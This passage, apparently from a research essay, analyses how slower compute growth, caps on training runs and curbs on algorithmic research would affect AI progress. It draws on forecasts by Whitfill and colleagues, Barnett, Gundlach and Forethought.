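Compute growth is more likely to slow than to stop. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues' model makes the time horizon depend on effective compute. It uses the formula given above for algorithmic progress, with experiment compute as the only research input, so in the long run algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If experiment and training compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to theirs, and halving compute growth halves it. When they added human researchers, whose number kept growing, halving compute growth reduced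 the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

Even in this model, algorithmic progress would not stop immediately if compute stopped growing. If β were 1, researchers with constant experiment compute would add the same absolute amount to efficiency every year. If efficiency had been tripling each year, it would rise about 6.5-fold in the five years after compute stopped growing, compared with 243-fold if the tripling had continued.

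For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the past trend suggests.

The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that level later, so more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months at the start of 2028. A milestone expected at the start of 2029 on the old trend would arrive a year late, and one expected at the start of 2033 would arrive five years late.

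Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between compute and the time horizon using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models were trained with the same algorithms within each family but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line that had a similar slope in both families and flattened a little at the top. Accounting for the flattening increased the projected delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

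These tests hold algorithms constant, so they can't show whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. The forecast relies on the assumption that it does. Otherwise, a compute slowdown would reduce only the direct contribution of larger training runs. The forecast also stops applying if a software intelligence explosion begins. If AI researchers can make up for missing experiments, the delays will be shorter.

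Growth in the total supply of compute is a poor guide to when a slowdown would affect the leading laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. A company can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it, though not for long. If a company had 10% of the world's capacity and increased it fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would have all of the world's capacity in a little over five years.

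### Caps on training runs

Governments could also slow compute growth deliberately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit, and training gpt-oss-120B took about five times. The coalition would also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms and data make models more capable with the same amount of compute.

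How fast such progress would weaken the cap depends on how much algorithms improve at 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Yearly gain in efficiency at the cap | Run with today's methods that a 10²⁴ FLOP run would match after five years | Cap needed after five years to keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3× | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10× | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP |

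If algorithmic progress were threefold, the coalition would have to lower the threshold for its ban below the level at which it now proposes to start monitoring. Forethought argues that scale-dependence makes a training cap more effective than people thought, because past estimates overstated how quickly algorithms improve at constant compute. If that is right, the case for banning research would be weaker.

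A gain of 1.5-fold a year looks optimistically low, though. Ho's comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which both fall within the proposed limit, gave a higher rate. The rate under an agreement should be lower than Ho's, because developers would have no new, larger models to generate training data, but they could still use existing large models.

Researchers disagree about how much limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that they may slow it substantially, because developers would get less from each method and find it harder to recognise good ones. Peter Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of the innovations he catalogued, as would a hardware limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training to test, because they produce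 the same result more efficiently.

Much of the disagreement disappears when finding a method is distinguished from benefiting from it. Barnett counts the innovations that researchers could have developed, weighting each equally. The experiments behind the Transformer would have stayed within both limits. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that everything invented by 2023, including the Transformer, brings only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP. A strict cap could therefore allow many discoveries but remove most of their value.

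Barnett's result may also become less reassuring to laboratories under a cap. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount used in the original research grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will be around 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Part of this growth may have happened because researchers had more chips. Barnett notes that under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

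A cap on the size of training runs has a different effect from a cap on chips. Suppose a company has enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the law limits runs to 10²⁴. It could use the same chips for 100 trials at the full permitted size, so it would no longer need to guess from small trials which methods will work. It would also have good reason to look for methods that work best at 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the theory of induced innovation, the cap would therefore encourage research that makes the cap less effective. Limits on chips or on experiments would make that research harder. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips and monitoring their use in addition to capping training runs.

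Export controls limit the supply of chips but not the size of training runs. Barnett expects them to have little effect on algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware for most innovations. Josephson expects them to slow the discovery of methods that need large experiments, but not to stop progress. He also warns that scale-independent improvements make it harder to choose a threshold for regulation, because models below any fixed limit can keep getting more capable.

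### Holding back algorithms while compute grows

Governments might instead try to slow research on algorithms and let training runs grow. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Forethought, the group's *AI 2040* plan would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

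Forethought doubts that this would work if most important methods are scale-dependent, because even a clumsy version of such a method is easy to notice at large scale. If nobody had invented the Transformer, a very poor version might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, compared with 1,000 times for a good version.

The same could happen with methods that are useless today. Suppose one breaks even at 10²⁶ FLOP and then improves with scale as quickly as method Q. Nobody would adopt it now, but at 10³² FLOP it would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 32. Slowing research also does not stop developers from adopting already published methods that become worthwhile only at larger scale.

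Someone still has to test a new method at large scale to notice that it works there. If regulators controlled every large cluster and approved each use, they could allow large training runs with known methods and refuse trials of new ones. Forethought's argument is therefore strongest where companies are free to experiment with their growing supply of chips. Even under strict control, the incentive to break the rules would increase as training runs grew, because a secret method that cut compute needs by a factor of 32 would be worth far more at 10³² FLOP than at 10²⁶.

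Davidson has pointed out that the plan would also leave more compute available for research if the agreement collapsed. In Forethought's picture, many of the methods researchers could then look for would be unexplored, because they work only at that scale. A cap on compute avoids that danger but gives researchers more reason to improve what they can do below the cap.
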